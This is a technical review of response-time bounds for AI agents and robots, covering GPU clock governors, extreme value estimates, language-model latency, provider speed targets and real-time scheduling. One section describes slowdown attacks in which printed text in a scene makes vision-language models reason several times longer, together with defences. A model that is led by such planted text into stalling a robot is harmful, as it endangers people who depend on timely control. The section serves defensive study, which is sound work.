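Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, shows how one overlooked hardware setting can invalidate the measurements. The experiments used two Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, small computers common in robots. The processor, the GPU and the memory each have their own clock. To save energy, software called a governor picks the lowest GPU clock at which it expects the network to meet its deadline. Existing governors estimate the running time *T* from the GPU clock *f* with a formula such as

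*T* = *k*/*f* + *b*

where *k* and *b* come from measurements. The constant *b* covers everything that does not depend on the GPU clock, including the time to move data to and from memory.

But *b* changes with the memory clock, which runs at 3,199 MHz on the boards' 25-watt power setting and 2,133 MHz on the 15-watt setting. If a developer measures the network at one setting and deploys it at the other, the formula won't account for the change.

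Kang fitted the formula at the faster memory clock, added a margin of 3.5% and ran a small image network at the slower one. On the larger board, the governor missed 25% to 28% of its deadlines, which ranged from 4.6 to 5.0 ms. After Kang refitted the formula from two measurements at the slower memory clock, the governor chose higher GPU clocks and missed at most 0.9% of its deadlines. The uncorrected governor also missed deadlines with five other networks, including two language models, and often missed every deadline.

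The effect is so large because the running times otherwise vary little. With all clocks locked, 99.99% of runs took no more than 10% longer than the median. The network almost always meets a deadline set slightly above this range, but it misses a large share of deadlines if the estimate is wrong by a few tenths of a millisecond.

With the slower memory clock, the small image network took about 16% longer, so a 20% margin would have covered it. That margin would not have covered a larger image network, which took 23% longer, or a calculation that mostly reads from memory, which took 45% longer. On the smaller board, one matrix multiplication even took 9% less time with the slower memory clock, though only at the highest GPU clock and with one software library.

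Reading the status file is not always enough to check the memory clock. On these boards, a bandwidth manager can override the clock speed the developer requested while the file still shows the requested value. Kang noticed only because a separate monitoring tool showed a different speed.

### When the measured conditions change

Kang also found misses that a short test would not reveal. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to produce each token within 27 ms. It missed 0.83% of its deadlines over the first 500 tokens and 9.9% over tokens 1,501 to 2,000. The model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text and reads them for every new token, so each token takes slightly longer than the last. The median time per token had risen by only 2.7%, but the deadline left almost no room for an increase. The GPU was already at its highest clock speed, so the governor could not compensate.

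A second job on the GPU had a greater effect. When an image network ran ten times a second alongside the language model, the median time per token rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 ms, but 31% of tokens took 42 or 43 ms because they waited for the image network. With a deadline of 28 ms, the model missed it 32% of the time.

Kang's remedy is to test the model briefly under the conditions of use before accepting a deadline. The governor produces 200 tokens while the second job runs, which takes about five seconds, and sets its margin from the slowest token. In this case it accepted only deadlines of 44 ms or longer, and the model then missed 0.11% of its deadlines.

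The remedy was less reliable for an image network close to its limit. In two of eight trials, the short test by chance did not include the slowest cases, and the governor set a clock speed at which the network missed about 3% of its deadlines. Adding a further 0.4 ms of margin lowered the average miss rate to 1.2% over ten new trials, but two of these still exceeded the 2% target. Raising the clock speed by one step eliminated all misses in eight more trials.

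Kang counts a setting as acceptable if it misses no more than 2% of deadlines, so none of these results is a hard guarantee. An average miss rate also doesn't show whether misses cluster. In some runs, the chance that one miss would follow another was 0.74, compared with about 0.001 if misses were independent, and up to 16 came in a row. An agent that acts 30 times a second would then go about half a second without a result on time.

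### Microseconds or seconds on the same processor

Chen and colleagues measured much shorter times at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility, a US experiment that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The facility uses small neural networks to help predict and control instabilities, and some must produce an output every millisecond. The researchers benchmarked eleven networks with between 3,000 and 8 million parameters, and included in the response times any delay before the operating system started the task.

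The smallest network produced its output within 3.6 microseconds (µs) in 99% of cycles on one processor core, and within 28 µs on a data-centre GPU. The GPU was slower because launching the work and copying data took longer than the arithmetic. The tasks had real-time priority, so the operating system ran them ahead of all ordinary programs. For the networks that ran every millisecond, the slowest cycle in the second half of each run was at most 21 to 45 µs above the median, depending on the hardware and software.

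Chen and colleagues then ran one network, which needed about 330 µs of every millisecond, at ordinary priority on a core shared with other programs. With one other busy program, it met all its deadlines. With four, it missed 19,935 out of 20,000, and its median response time was 5.3 seconds. The likely reason is that an ordinary scheduler divides the core roughly equally among busy programs. The network gets about 500 µs of each millisecond with one competitor, which is enough, but only about 200 µs with four, so unfinished work accumulates and each response comes later than the one before.

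Moving the network to the GPU did not help. It missed 18,937 deadlines there, because a program on the same crowded core still had to start each run. With real-time priority and the same four competitors, the network missed none on either the processor or the GPU, and its slowest response on the processor was 343 µs.

If a task with real-time priority never pauses, Linux by default suspends it for about 50 ms in every second so that other programs can run. Kang discovered this when delays of that length appeared in the measurements for no obvious reason.

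The fusion benchmark also shows that a network can run slower on a lightly loaded machine. One network took 89 µs when it ran 1,000 times a second and 228 µs when it ran 400 times a second. In another test, the GPU lowered its clock speed during idle moments, and a large network missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, nearly all of them at the lower speed. A developer who tests a network by running it continuously may therefore underestimate how long it takes in normal use.

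These measurements are thorough, though each run lasted 20 seconds and used random numbers as inputs. They show how repeatable the timing was under those conditions, but do not set an upper limit on the network's running time over months of operation.

### Estimating the chance of a very slow run

Aviation standards for critical functions can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour. Such failures are too rare to observe in any practical number of tests. Measurements from 1,000 runs, for example, can by themselves support estimates only down to a probability of about one in a thousand per run. *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis for Multi-path Programs* (Cucu-Grosjean, Santinelli and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates rare extremes from a limited sample. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the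 height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

The engineer divides the measured running times into blocks of equal size, keeps the longest time from each block and fits a curve to these maxima. If the times are independent and come from the same distribution, and their maxima settle into a stable pattern as the blocks grow, theory allows only three families of curve. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues use the Gumbel family, after a test that it fits. The probability that the longest time *M* in a block exceeds *x* is then

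P(*M* > *x*) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*))

where *μ* sets the position of the curve and *σ* its spread. Suppose that *μ* is 5 ms and *σ* is 0.1 ms. The chance that the longest run in a block exceeds 5.7 ms is then about one in 1,100, and the chance that it exceeds 7.1 ms is less than one in a billion. The engineer chooses an acceptable probability and reads off the corresponding time. In their experiments, Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues needed no more than 650 runs per program, and their estimates were within 15% of the tightest that any probabilistic method could give.

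The most important objection is that running times on ordinary hardware are not independent. A run leaves data in the cache, warms the chip and may change its clock speed, all of which affect the next run. Kang's missed deadlines, for example, came in bursts. If slow runs come in groups, 1,000 measurements contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones, and the fitted curve can make long delays look rarer than they are.

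Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues address this by changing the hardware. Their method requires a processor that randomises the timing of components such as caches, so that timing varies only by chance. During testing, operations whose duration depends on the data always take their longest time, and the engineer resets the hardware before each run. These conditions make the mathematics sound, but the researchers say the method cannot be applied to standard hardware without such randomisation. It therefore cannot be used on the GPUs that run most large networks.

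*Statistical, Stochastic or Probabilistic (Worst-Case Execution) Execution Time?* (Cucu-Grosjean, 2024) describes a more recent reply that works with ordinary measurements. The engineer divides the sequence of running times into stretches within which the times are independent, fits a curve to each stretch, and uses the most pessimistic curve. This accounts for changes in behaviour that occurred during the tests, but not for a state that never occurred. For example, the small image network on Kang's larger board typically took 4.1 ms with the fast memory clock and 4.8 ms with the slow one, and a curve fitted only to measurements at the fast clock contains no information about running times at the slow one.

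Kang used the slowest of 200 test runs as a guard instead of fitting a curve. If the runs were independent, there would be about a 98% chance that the guard is longer than the time within which 98% of runs finish. Nearby runs turned out to be correlated, so Kang treats the guard as a cautious rule of thumb and attaches no confidence level to it.

### Which claims each bound can support

To claim that a network never takes longer than 50 ms, a designer needs a static bound and a trustworthy model of the hardware. Today that is realistic for small networks on simple or specially designed processors. For a commercial GPU, the designer would have to assume that shared memory causes no delays, even though those delays are among the largest.

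An estimate from extreme value theory can support a claim such as a less than one-in-a-billion chance that a run exceeds 50 ms. The claim holds only if the agent's future working conditions resemble those of the tests. The designer can defend that assumption on randomised hardware by citing the chip's design, but on ordinary hardware has to argue that the tests covered every relevant clock setting, temperature and combination of programs.

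The longest measured time plus a margin shows only that the network met its deadline under the tested conditions. Fixing the clocks and using real-time priority make the agent more likely to stay within those conditions, which makes the measurement more useful. Measurement may be enough for a soft deadline, such as the delivery robot's route update, but not for its emergency stop. At 20 decisions a second, even Kang's 2% limit would allow a late answer every 2.5 seconds on average, so the stop needs a static bound of its own.

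## Bounding how long a language-model agent takes

Bounding the time a language model needs for one token isn't enough to bound how long an agent will take, because the agent generates an unknown number of tokens, often calls the model several times before it acts, and may have to wait for a network or other programs between calls.

### The response time as a sum

*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (Bari, Hegde and de Veciana, 2025) divides a language model's work into two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. When a request arrives, the server can count the tokens in the prompt but not those in the answer.

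An agent usually takes several steps. In each one it calls the model once and then perhaps uses a tool, such as a map search or a route planner. Its response time *T* over *K* steps is

*T* = the sum over all *K* steps of (*Q* + *N* + *P* + *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ + *U*)

where

- *Q* is the time the request waits in a queue
- *N* is the time the request and the answer spend crossing the network
- *P* is the time to read the prompt
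- *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the times to generate each of the *n* tokens in the answer
- *U* is the time the tools take

All of these, including *n*, can change from step to step. The designer can cap some of them, but each cap leaves something open.

| Part of the sum | What the designer can cap | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps, *K* | The steps allowed per task | Whether the agent has a plan by then |
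| Number of tokens, *n* | The tokens allowed per answer | Whether the answer is complete |
| Reading the prompt, *P* | The length of the prompt | How much of it the server still has in memory |
| Time per token, *g* | The load on the designer's own hardware | The load on anyone else's |
| Tools, *U* | The wait for each tool | Whether the tool has finished its job |
| Queue and network, *Q* and *N* | Only how long the agent waits | Whether an answer ever arrives |

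A timer in the agent's own software can also limit the total time by ending the wait after a set period. The designer then knows the longest the agent will wait, but not whether it will have a plan by then.

Generating tokens usually takes the most time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that it accounts for 91% to 98.6% of the time agents spend on model calls, because the server keeps most of the prompt in memory from the previous step, which leaves little of it to process. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, measured eight agents that do research, write code or answer questions. Generation took 60% to 98% of the total time while the server could keep up with requests. Under the heaviest load they tested, queueing took up to 69%.

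### Choosing a token cap

Since the number of tokens matters most, the obvious first step is to cap it. At 24 ms per token, a model can generate 41 tokens in one second, not counting the time it takes to read the prompt. A cap of 2,000 tokens lets it generate for up to 48 seconds. This speed is realistic for hosted models. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 43 developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and found median speeds equivalent to 21 and 29 ms per token.

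Choosing the cap is hard because answers vary widely in length. In the same logs, the median answer had 214 tokens, which take about 5 seconds at 24 ms each. A cap of 2,000 tokens makes the worst case more than nine times as long as that, yet it would cut off between 1% and 10% of the answers. To let 99% of Claude's answers finish, the cap would have to be about 6,600 tokens, or 158 seconds. Coding answers may be longer than a robot's, but a robot's designer must also choose between reserving time that the model seldom uses and cutting some answers short.

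An answer cut short may be worse than a late one if it contains no action. Models that reason before they answer put the action at the end, so the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues cut off at its limit scored close to zero. Prahlad and colleagues had their driving coach give the action first. The model outputs one of three control words, for no intervention, a warning or direct control of the car, and then a sentence for the driver. If the cap cuts off the sentence, the model has already given its decision. However, it has to decide before writing any reasoning.

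Software can also force the answer into a fixed format by blocking every token that would break the format. In *ARID*, Chen and Kuo (2026) used this method on a small Jetson board to extract four items, such as the failed component and the repair, from maintenance records. When they switched from aircraft records to records about ground equipment and buildings, at least 99.8% of the outputs still had the right format, but accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.4%.

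A designer could also restrict the model's output to a list of complete actions, each at most ten tokens long. A ten-token cap would then never cut an action off, and generation would take at most 240 ms if each token took at most 24 ms. The model would always output a permitted action within that time, but it might choose the wrong one, and it could not write out any reasoning first.

### What widens the spread

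The time to read a prompt depends less on its length than on how much of it the server has cached. In the coding logs, the median call reused more than 100,000 tokens of earlier context and added fewer than 900 new ones. If the server has discarded the cached part, it has to process the whole prompt again. This happened mostly after the user had paused, so an agent that seldom replans could face the same delay when something unexpected happens and it needs a new plan.

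*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, with a context of 32,000 tokens, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters typically produced their first token within 0.09 to 0.75 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 6 to 9 seconds. Discarded context is a plausible cause of the delays, though the study did not measure it.

A growing context also slows every later token, as Kang found on a Jetson board. In the coding logs, Codex's median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000. The estimated wait for the first token roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds. A test that starts each run with an empty context will therefore underestimate how long the agent takes after hours of work.

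Servers save money by processing several users' requests together in a batch. *SLICE* (Chow, 2025) measured how much batching slows token generation on a desktop graphics card running a 6-billion-parameter model. The time per token rose almost in proportion to the batch size and exceeded 120 ms with more than nine requests. At that speed, one second allows 8 tokens instead of 41. Chow's scheduler gives urgent tasks priority and lets many more tasks meet their targets, but it does not guarantee that any particular task will.

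Another user's long prompt can cause an even longer delay. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, ran a model with 8 billion parameters on a data-centre GPU, using two common server programs. With one of them, under a light load, the median wait for the first token was 0.52 seconds, but 5% of requests waited more than 12.5 seconds (the 95th percentile). By default, that program processed each long prompt without interruption while every other request waited, just as a brake check waits for a route update when there is no preemption. When Anwar and Keshvadi set it to process prompts in pieces, the 95th percentile fell from 24 times the median to 6.6 times.

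Once requests arrive faster than the server can handle them, the queue has no maximum length. If the server completes a fraction *δ* fewer requests than arrive, a request that arrives after *t* seconds waits about

*δt* / (1 − *δ*)

With a shortfall of 4.4%, the wait is 28 seconds after ten minutes and nearly three minutes after an hour. The formula overestimated the waits that Anwar and Keshvadi measured by a factor of 1.6 on average, because their simulated agents waited for earlier requests to finish before sending later ones. But the wait grows for as long as the overload lasts, so bounding it requires limiting how many requests the server accepts.

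Failures add further delays. If an agent gives up on each call after 5 seconds and retries twice, it may spend 15 seconds without getting an answer, and the extra requests slow an overloaded server further. Restarting a server takes much longer. The two programs Anwar and Keshvadi tested took an average of 136 and 157 seconds to become ready again, even though the hardware was already running.

These risks grow with each call an agent makes. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being very slow, an agent that makes nine calls has an almost 9% chance of at least one very slow call. The number of calls is also unpredictable. When Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent the same requests twice with the same random seed, the number of calls per request differed by 12.9 on average, although a typical request took only about 17 calls.

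Across the eight agents tested, the 95th percentile of total time was up to 6.6 times the median, mainly because some agents kept calling the model without making progress. Two agents largely avoided this problem. One had a strict limit on its number of searches, and the other had a supervising agent that stopped the work when it stalled.

Tool-call durations also have a long tail. In the coding logs, only 4% of tool calls took more than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of the total tool time.

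### Measured response times

Few published measurements come from machines that move. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a system in which language models coordinate several robots, includes measurements for a hosted model and an on-board model. The table compares these with measurements from the coding logs and from Chen and Kuo's board, which was limited to 80 tokens per answer.

| Model and task | Typical time | Slow cases | Slowest |
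|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models, one call by a coding agent (Zhu and colleagues) | 4.9 s (median) | 10% over 20 s, 1% over 78 s | not given |
| Hosted GPT-4o, planning for robots (*DynaHMRC*) | 6.1 s (mean) | 5% over 8.6 s | 14.1 s |
| Qwen3-4B on a Jetson board, planning for robots (*DynaHMRC*) | 12.4 s (mean) | 5% over 15.9 s | 20.1 s |
| Qwen2.5-3B on a Jetson board, extracting data (Chen and Kuo) | 5.3 s (median) | 1% over 5.7 s | 11.9 s |

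The median request to a coding agent took 38 seconds, including all steps and tool use, and 1% took more than 44 minutes.

The times vary less when the model runs on board, but Chen and Kuo's results show why a percentile is a poor basis for a hard deadline. Of 300 records, 99% took less than 5.7 seconds. Adding a 20% margin would put the deadline at 6.8 seconds, but the slowest record took 11.9 seconds, even though all had the same token cap. Chen and Kuo state that their figures are not a worst-case guarantee.

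The on-board model also has less time to reason than its speed suggests. *LocalNav* (2026), a navigation system for a four-legged robot, used hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro as its benchmark. Gemini's median response time over 475 queries was 9.5 seconds (mean 10.9, standard deviation 5.7). A Jetson board can generate about 400 tokens in a similar time, but the developers aimed for 200 because mapping and local path planning need the same GPU.

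### Service targets for hosted models

Providers sell faster service with speed targets, but these targets don't guarantee that any particular request will be fast. In OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, the target for GPT-5.6 Sol is "99% > 80 tokens per second". According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, the company calculates such targets from the median request in each five-minute period, so the 99% appears to refer to periods, not requests. Almost half the requests in every period could be arbitrarily slow without breaching the target. Microsoft uses the same calculation for the OpenAI models it hosts.

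OpenAI lists 99.9% availability but no speed target for models from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. That level of availability permits about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, customers with eligible contracts may receive service credits if the company misses a speed target for an older model. These credits compensate the business but don't help a robot that was waiting for a plan.

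Both companies may also move requests from the fast service to the standard one if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Microsoft's threshold is a rise of more than 50% in under 15 minutes, and Microsoft may also move requests at times of peak demand. If a road closure made a whole fleet of delivery robots replan at once, they could lose the fast service while replanning.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends publishing the median and the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of latency for each model and provider. These statistics would help designers choose a provider, but they would describe past requests and would not limit how long the next one could take. Even if the published 99th percentile were accurate, an agent that calls a model every ten seconds would have a call exceed it about once every 17 minutes.

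### Text that slows a model down

Percentiles are also reliable only if nobody is trying to slow the model down. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) reported that text placed in a scene can make a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, reason for much longer. They tested three models on 3,000 road images, and the largest slowdown was 6.96 times. In an office test with printed text and a live camera, one model took 4.74 times as long and the other two took about twice as long.

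Slowdowns can exceed these figures. In a further comparison on 100 images, one of the models slowed down almost 17-fold on average. Han and colleagues did not test a moving robot, so the effect on a real journey is uncertain. But the finding undermines any deadline based on ordinary operation, including one from extreme value theory, because an attacker can make a one-in-a-million delay frequent.

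Han and colleagues recommend hard time limits, token budgets and early detection of long answers. A hard time limit works whatever the cause of the delay, provided the timer runs separately from the model. Software that checks the clock only between tokens, for example, cannot stop the model while the model is processing a long prompt.

A token cap limits how much an attacker can slow the model's generation. If normal answers have 100 tokens and the cap is 150, generation can take at most about 1.5 times as long as usual, but with a cap of 2,000 it can take 20 times as long. A tight cap is therefore a security measure too, as long as the model can finish its normal answers within it.

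Detecting long answers early saves time but doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet its deadline, because some long answers will still escape detection. Han and colleagues found that a score based on the first few dozen tokens correlated fairly strongly with the total time (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). Generating those tokens also takes most of a second at 24 ms each, which is more than the 520 ms left for planning in the example of the braking car.

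After any of these defences stops the model, the agent still needs an action to take. *Mobile Embodied Agent Network (MEAN)* (2026) proposes a small model on the device that supplies an emergency action when a large remote model is late. An attacker could still trigger the limit repeatedly and keep a delivery robot standing on the pavement, which is a nuisance but much safer than letting the robot move while it waits for its plan.

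### Whether faster chips and smaller models will solve the problem

Faster hardware shortens slow answers as well as typical ones. *DynaHMRC* reports that moving the same model to a desktop graphics card cut the mean time from 12.4 to 4.2 seconds and the longest from 20.1 to 5.7. With a fixed token cap, the worst-case generation time falls in proportion to the time per token. But to generate 2,000 tokens in the braking car's 520 ms, a model would need to be about 90 times faster than one that takes 24 ms per token.

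A faster chip does much less to shorten delays from queues, networks and outages. On Anwar and Keshvadi's server, the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 24 times as long as the median request on the same chip, and a change to the scheduling narrowed the gap. Operators may also use a faster chip to serve more users at once, which lengthens the time per token again.

Developers can use the extra speed for longer reasoning instead. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports that GPT-5's median wait for the first token was 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. A chip 25 times as fast would only reduce the wait at the highest setting to the current wait at the lowest.

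Smaller models also sometimes take much longer than usual to respond. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares a 1-billion-parameter language model with a simple decision network. The network took 1.2 to 1.5 ms per decision, whereas the language model took anywhere from almost no time to 1.26 seconds. The paper describes this as fast enough for infrequent tactical decisions, which is reasonable if something else handles emergencies. A smaller model may also make worse decisions, as Prahlad and colleagues found.

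Faster chips help most when the amount of computation hardly varies. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured robot policies that produce a fixed number of movements at a time. On a Jetson AGX Thor board, one policy, π0.5, had a median run time of 405 ms, and 90% of its runs took between 392 and 426 ms. Another had a median of 250 ms but a 95th percentile of 360 ms, so even these policies need careful measurement. A faster chip could let a policy like π0.5 nearly always meet a deadline that it now misses. For a language model that reasons at length, a faster chip could do this only if the model's tokens were capped and no other work competed for the processor.

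## Showing that every task still meets its deadline

A worst-case execution time (WCET) applies to a task that has the processor to itself. On a robot, several tasks usually share a processor and wait for one another, so the designer also has to calculate whether each one finishes on time despite the waiting. The same calculation shows how much a slow planner can delay the tasks that keep the robot safe.

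Suppose a robot runs three tasks on one processor. The monitor decides when a simple fallback controller should take over from the agent, the controller drives the motors, and the planner is a small neural network. Each run of a task must finish before the next is due to start, so the task's deadline equals its period.

| Task | WCET | Period and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2 ms | 10 ms |
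| Controller | 5 ms | 25 ms |
| Planner | 30 ms | 100 ms |

### Utilisation tests

A task's utilisation is its WCET divided by its period, the share of the processor's time it needs. Here the shares are 20%, 20% and 30%, or 70% in total. No scheduling rule can fit more than 100% on one processor, but whether every task meets its deadline at a lower total depends on the rule.

Under earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling, the processor always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. *Deadline Task Scheduling*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that when deadlines equal periods and tasks can interrupt one another at any moment, every task meets its deadline if total processor utilization is at most 100%.

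Under rate-monotonic scheduling, each task has a fixed priority, and tasks that run more often have higher priority. Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that *n* tasks always fit under this rule if their total utilisation is at most

*n*(2^(1/*n*) − 1)

For three tasks the limit is 78%, and it falls towards 69% as the number of tasks grows. The robot's 70% passes.

A set of tasks that fails this test may still meet every deadline. The test would reject the robot's planner if its WCET were more than about 38 ms, but the planner could take 60 ms and still finish by its deadline, with the processor busy all the time.

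Adding processors can help less than the added capacity suggests. Suppose two processors share three tasks under EDF, and any task can run on either. Two of the tasks need 1 ms every 99 ms, and the third needs 100 ms every 100 ms. If all three become ready at the same time, the short tasks have the nearest deadlines and run first, one on each processor. The long task starts 1 ms late and misses its deadline, although the total utilisation is only 102% of one processor. The same can happen with any number of processors. Designers can avoid it by assigning each task to one processor and testing each processor separately.

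### Response-time analysis

Utilisation tests do not show how long each task takes to respond. For fixed priorities, designers can calculate this with response-time analysis, which Burns and Davis (2017), in *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*, trace to papers from 1986 and 1993. A task's longest response time *R* is the smallest solution of

*R* = *C* + *B* + ⌈*R*/*T*₁⌉*C*₁ + ⌈*R*/*T*₂⌉*C*₂ + …

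where

- *C* is the task's own WCET, which the designer has already bounded
- *B* is the blocking time, the longest that a lower-priority task can make it wait
- *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the periods of the higher-priority tasks, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are their WCETs
- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈*R*/*T*₁⌉ is how often the first of those tasks can come due during *R*

Because *R* appears on both sides, the designer starts with a low guess, works out the right-hand side, and puts the result back in until it stops changing. If the result exceeds the deadline, the task is not guaranteed to finish on time.

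Assume first that a task can interrupt any lower-priority task at once, so *B* is zero. The monitor has the highest priority and responds within 2 ms. The controller may have to wait for the monitor once, and responds within 7 ms. For the planner, the steps are:

- First guess: 30 ms
- 30 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 46 ms
- 30 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 50 ms
- 30 + 5 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 50 ms, so the calculation stops

### Why the planner's running time can drop out

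Now suppose the planner contains a 12 ms segment that nothing can interrupt. If the monitor comes due just after that segment starts, it waits almost 12 ms and then runs for 2 ms, so its response time is almost 14 ms and it misses its deadline. If the designer cuts the planner's work into segments of at most 8 ms, all three tasks meet their deadlines.

| Planner's longest uninterruptible segment | Monitor (deadline 10 ms) | Controller (deadline 25 ms) | Planner (deadline 100 ms) |
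|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 ms | 7 ms | 50 ms |
| 12 ms | 14 ms | 23 ms | 50 ms |
| 8 ms | 10 ms | 17 ms | 50 ms |

With 8 ms segments, the monitor finishes exactly at its deadline. The calculation leaves out the time the processor takes to switch between tasks, so a real design would use shorter segments.

The calculations for the monitor and the controller include the planner's longest segment but not its total running time of 30 ms. Suppose a language model that runs for six seconds, or for an unknown time, replaced the planner without lengthening that segment. It might miss its own deadline every time, but the monitor would still respond within 10 ms and the controller within 17 ms. This makes it possible to run a predictable safety system beside an unpredictable AI, as Musliner and colleagues proposed.

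For this to work, the planner must have the lowest priority, its segments must have a known maximum length, and it must not slow the other tasks in any way the formula omits. Plain EDF does not meet the first condition, because a planner that overruns soon has the nearest deadline, and the processor runs it ahead of the monitor.

### Locks and the Mars Pathfinder resets

Tasks also block one another when they share data. A lock prevents one task from reading data while another is halfway through changing it. Suppose the planner holds a lock for 1 ms while it writes a new plan, and the monitor needs the same lock to read the plan. The monitor should wait at most 1 ms, but tasks with priorities between the two can interrupt the planner while it holds the lock. If the controller runs for 5 ms and a map update for 20 ms, the monitor waits 26 ms or more, even though both of those tasks are less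 urgent than the monitor. Engineers call this priority inversion.

Priority inversion caused the computer resets on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997. *What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1997) is a first-hand account by the leader of the lander's software team. The computer exchanged data with its instruments every 125 ms. A high-priority task distributed the new data and had to finish before the highest-priority task set up the next exchange.

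The distribution task shared a lock with the low-priority task for the weather instrument. On Mars, medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock, so the distribution task had to wait for all of them. The highest-priority task then detected that the distribution was unfinished and reset the computer. The reset lost no collected data, but it postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

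The fix was to turn on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. Medium-priority tasks can then no longer interrupt the task holding the lock. In the robot example, the monitor's wait falls back to 1 ms, which the designer can use as *B*. Jones and Reeves (1997) attribute the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

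The lander's operating system already supported priority inheritance, but its supplier had left the option off for these locks to save time. Reeves recounts that the team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it. Their tests had not covered data rates as high as the lander achieved on Mars. After the resets, they reproduced the fault in the laboratory within 18 hours, using a logging tool they had deliberately kept in the flight software.

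### Budget servers

A designer can also limit how much processor time each task gets. In Linux, the SCHED_DEADLINE scheduling policy does this by combining EDF with a budget for each task. The designer gives every task a runtime, a period and a deadline, which for the robot's planner could be 30 ms, 100 ms and 100 ms.

As a task runs, the scheduler subtracts the time used from the task's budget. When the budget reaches zero, the scheduler suspends the task until its current deadline, then refills the budget and moves the deadline one period later. A plan that needs 3 seconds of processor time would therefore take about 10 seconds, and the other tasks would still receive their own budgets on time.

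One more rule stops a task from saving up its budget and using it all at once. Suppose the planner pauses and wakes with 20 ms of budget left and 40 ms before its deadline. It could then use half the processor until the deadline, although its share is 30%. The scheduler therefore resets its budget to 30 ms and sets a new deadline 100 ms away.

Linux also rejects a new task if the budgets would add up to more than a limit, by default 95% of the available processor time. But according to the Linux kernel documentation, a task is guaranteed to meet its deadlines only if its budget is at least its WCET. If the monitor has a budget of 2 ms but needs 2.1 ms, the scheduler suspends it just before it finishes. The monitor therefore still needs a reliable bound on its running time, while a guess is enough for the planner.

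### Mixed-criticality scheduling

Reliable bounds are often much longer than typical running times, so a designer who reserves the full bound for every task may need a much faster processor. In 2007 Vestal proposed giving the same task several WCET estimates, with longer estimates for claims that need more assurance. Burns and Davis survey the research that followed, which they call mixed-criticality scheduling. A task's criticality is the level of assurance it needs against failure.

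Suppose the robot's 2 ms and 5 ms come from measurements, and static analysis can prove only upper bounds of 4 ms for the monitor and 8 ms for the controller. With the proven figures, total utilisation rises to 102%, so the three tasks can't all fit. But if planner segments last at most 5 ms, the monitor still responds within 9 ms and the controller within 25 ms, so both meet their deadlines whatever else the planner does. With the measured figures, the planner meets its deadline too. A safety inspector needs the guarantee based on the proven figures, but the measured figures are enough for claims about ordinary performance.

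This is simple because the planner has the lowest priority. But a less critical task may have a higher priority than a critical one. For example, under rate-monotonic scheduling, a loudspeaker task that needs new sound every 5 ms would have a higher priority than the monitor. Under adaptive mixed criticality, the scheduler drops all less critical tasks as soon as any task runs longer than its shorter estimate. Burns and Davis warn that a system can meet every deadline before and after such a change and still miss one during it, so the analysis has to cover the change too.

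If designers instead always ranked critical tasks above less critical ones, a critical self-test that runs for 40 ms once a minute would interrupt the sound, even if the test could easily have waited. Burns and Davis report that no fixed increase in processor speed is always enough to make up for this kind of ranking.

### Why GPUs strain the model

Budgets and priorities work only if the scheduler can take the processor away from a running task. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI accelerators, including GPUs, omit the circuits needed for this to save power and space.

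A program sends work to the GPU in pieces called kernels. *curtSCHED* (Zhang and Mueller) explains that, within one program, a kernel that has started runs until it finishes, and a higher priority affects only which kernel starts next. So if the monitor also needs the GPU, *B* is at least as long as the planner's longest kernel.

Separate programs take turns on the GPU, but not in order of urgency. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* that Nvidia's driver for embedded boards ignores the priorities set in the operating system. Starting an unimportant program can therefore delay an urgent one. The delay is hard to diagnose because Nvidia's measurement tools do not show the switches between programs, so the kernels just look slow. The researchers changed the driver so that only the most urgent program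 stays in the queue. In the simpler of their two versions, the GPU may sit idle while that program runs on the CPU.

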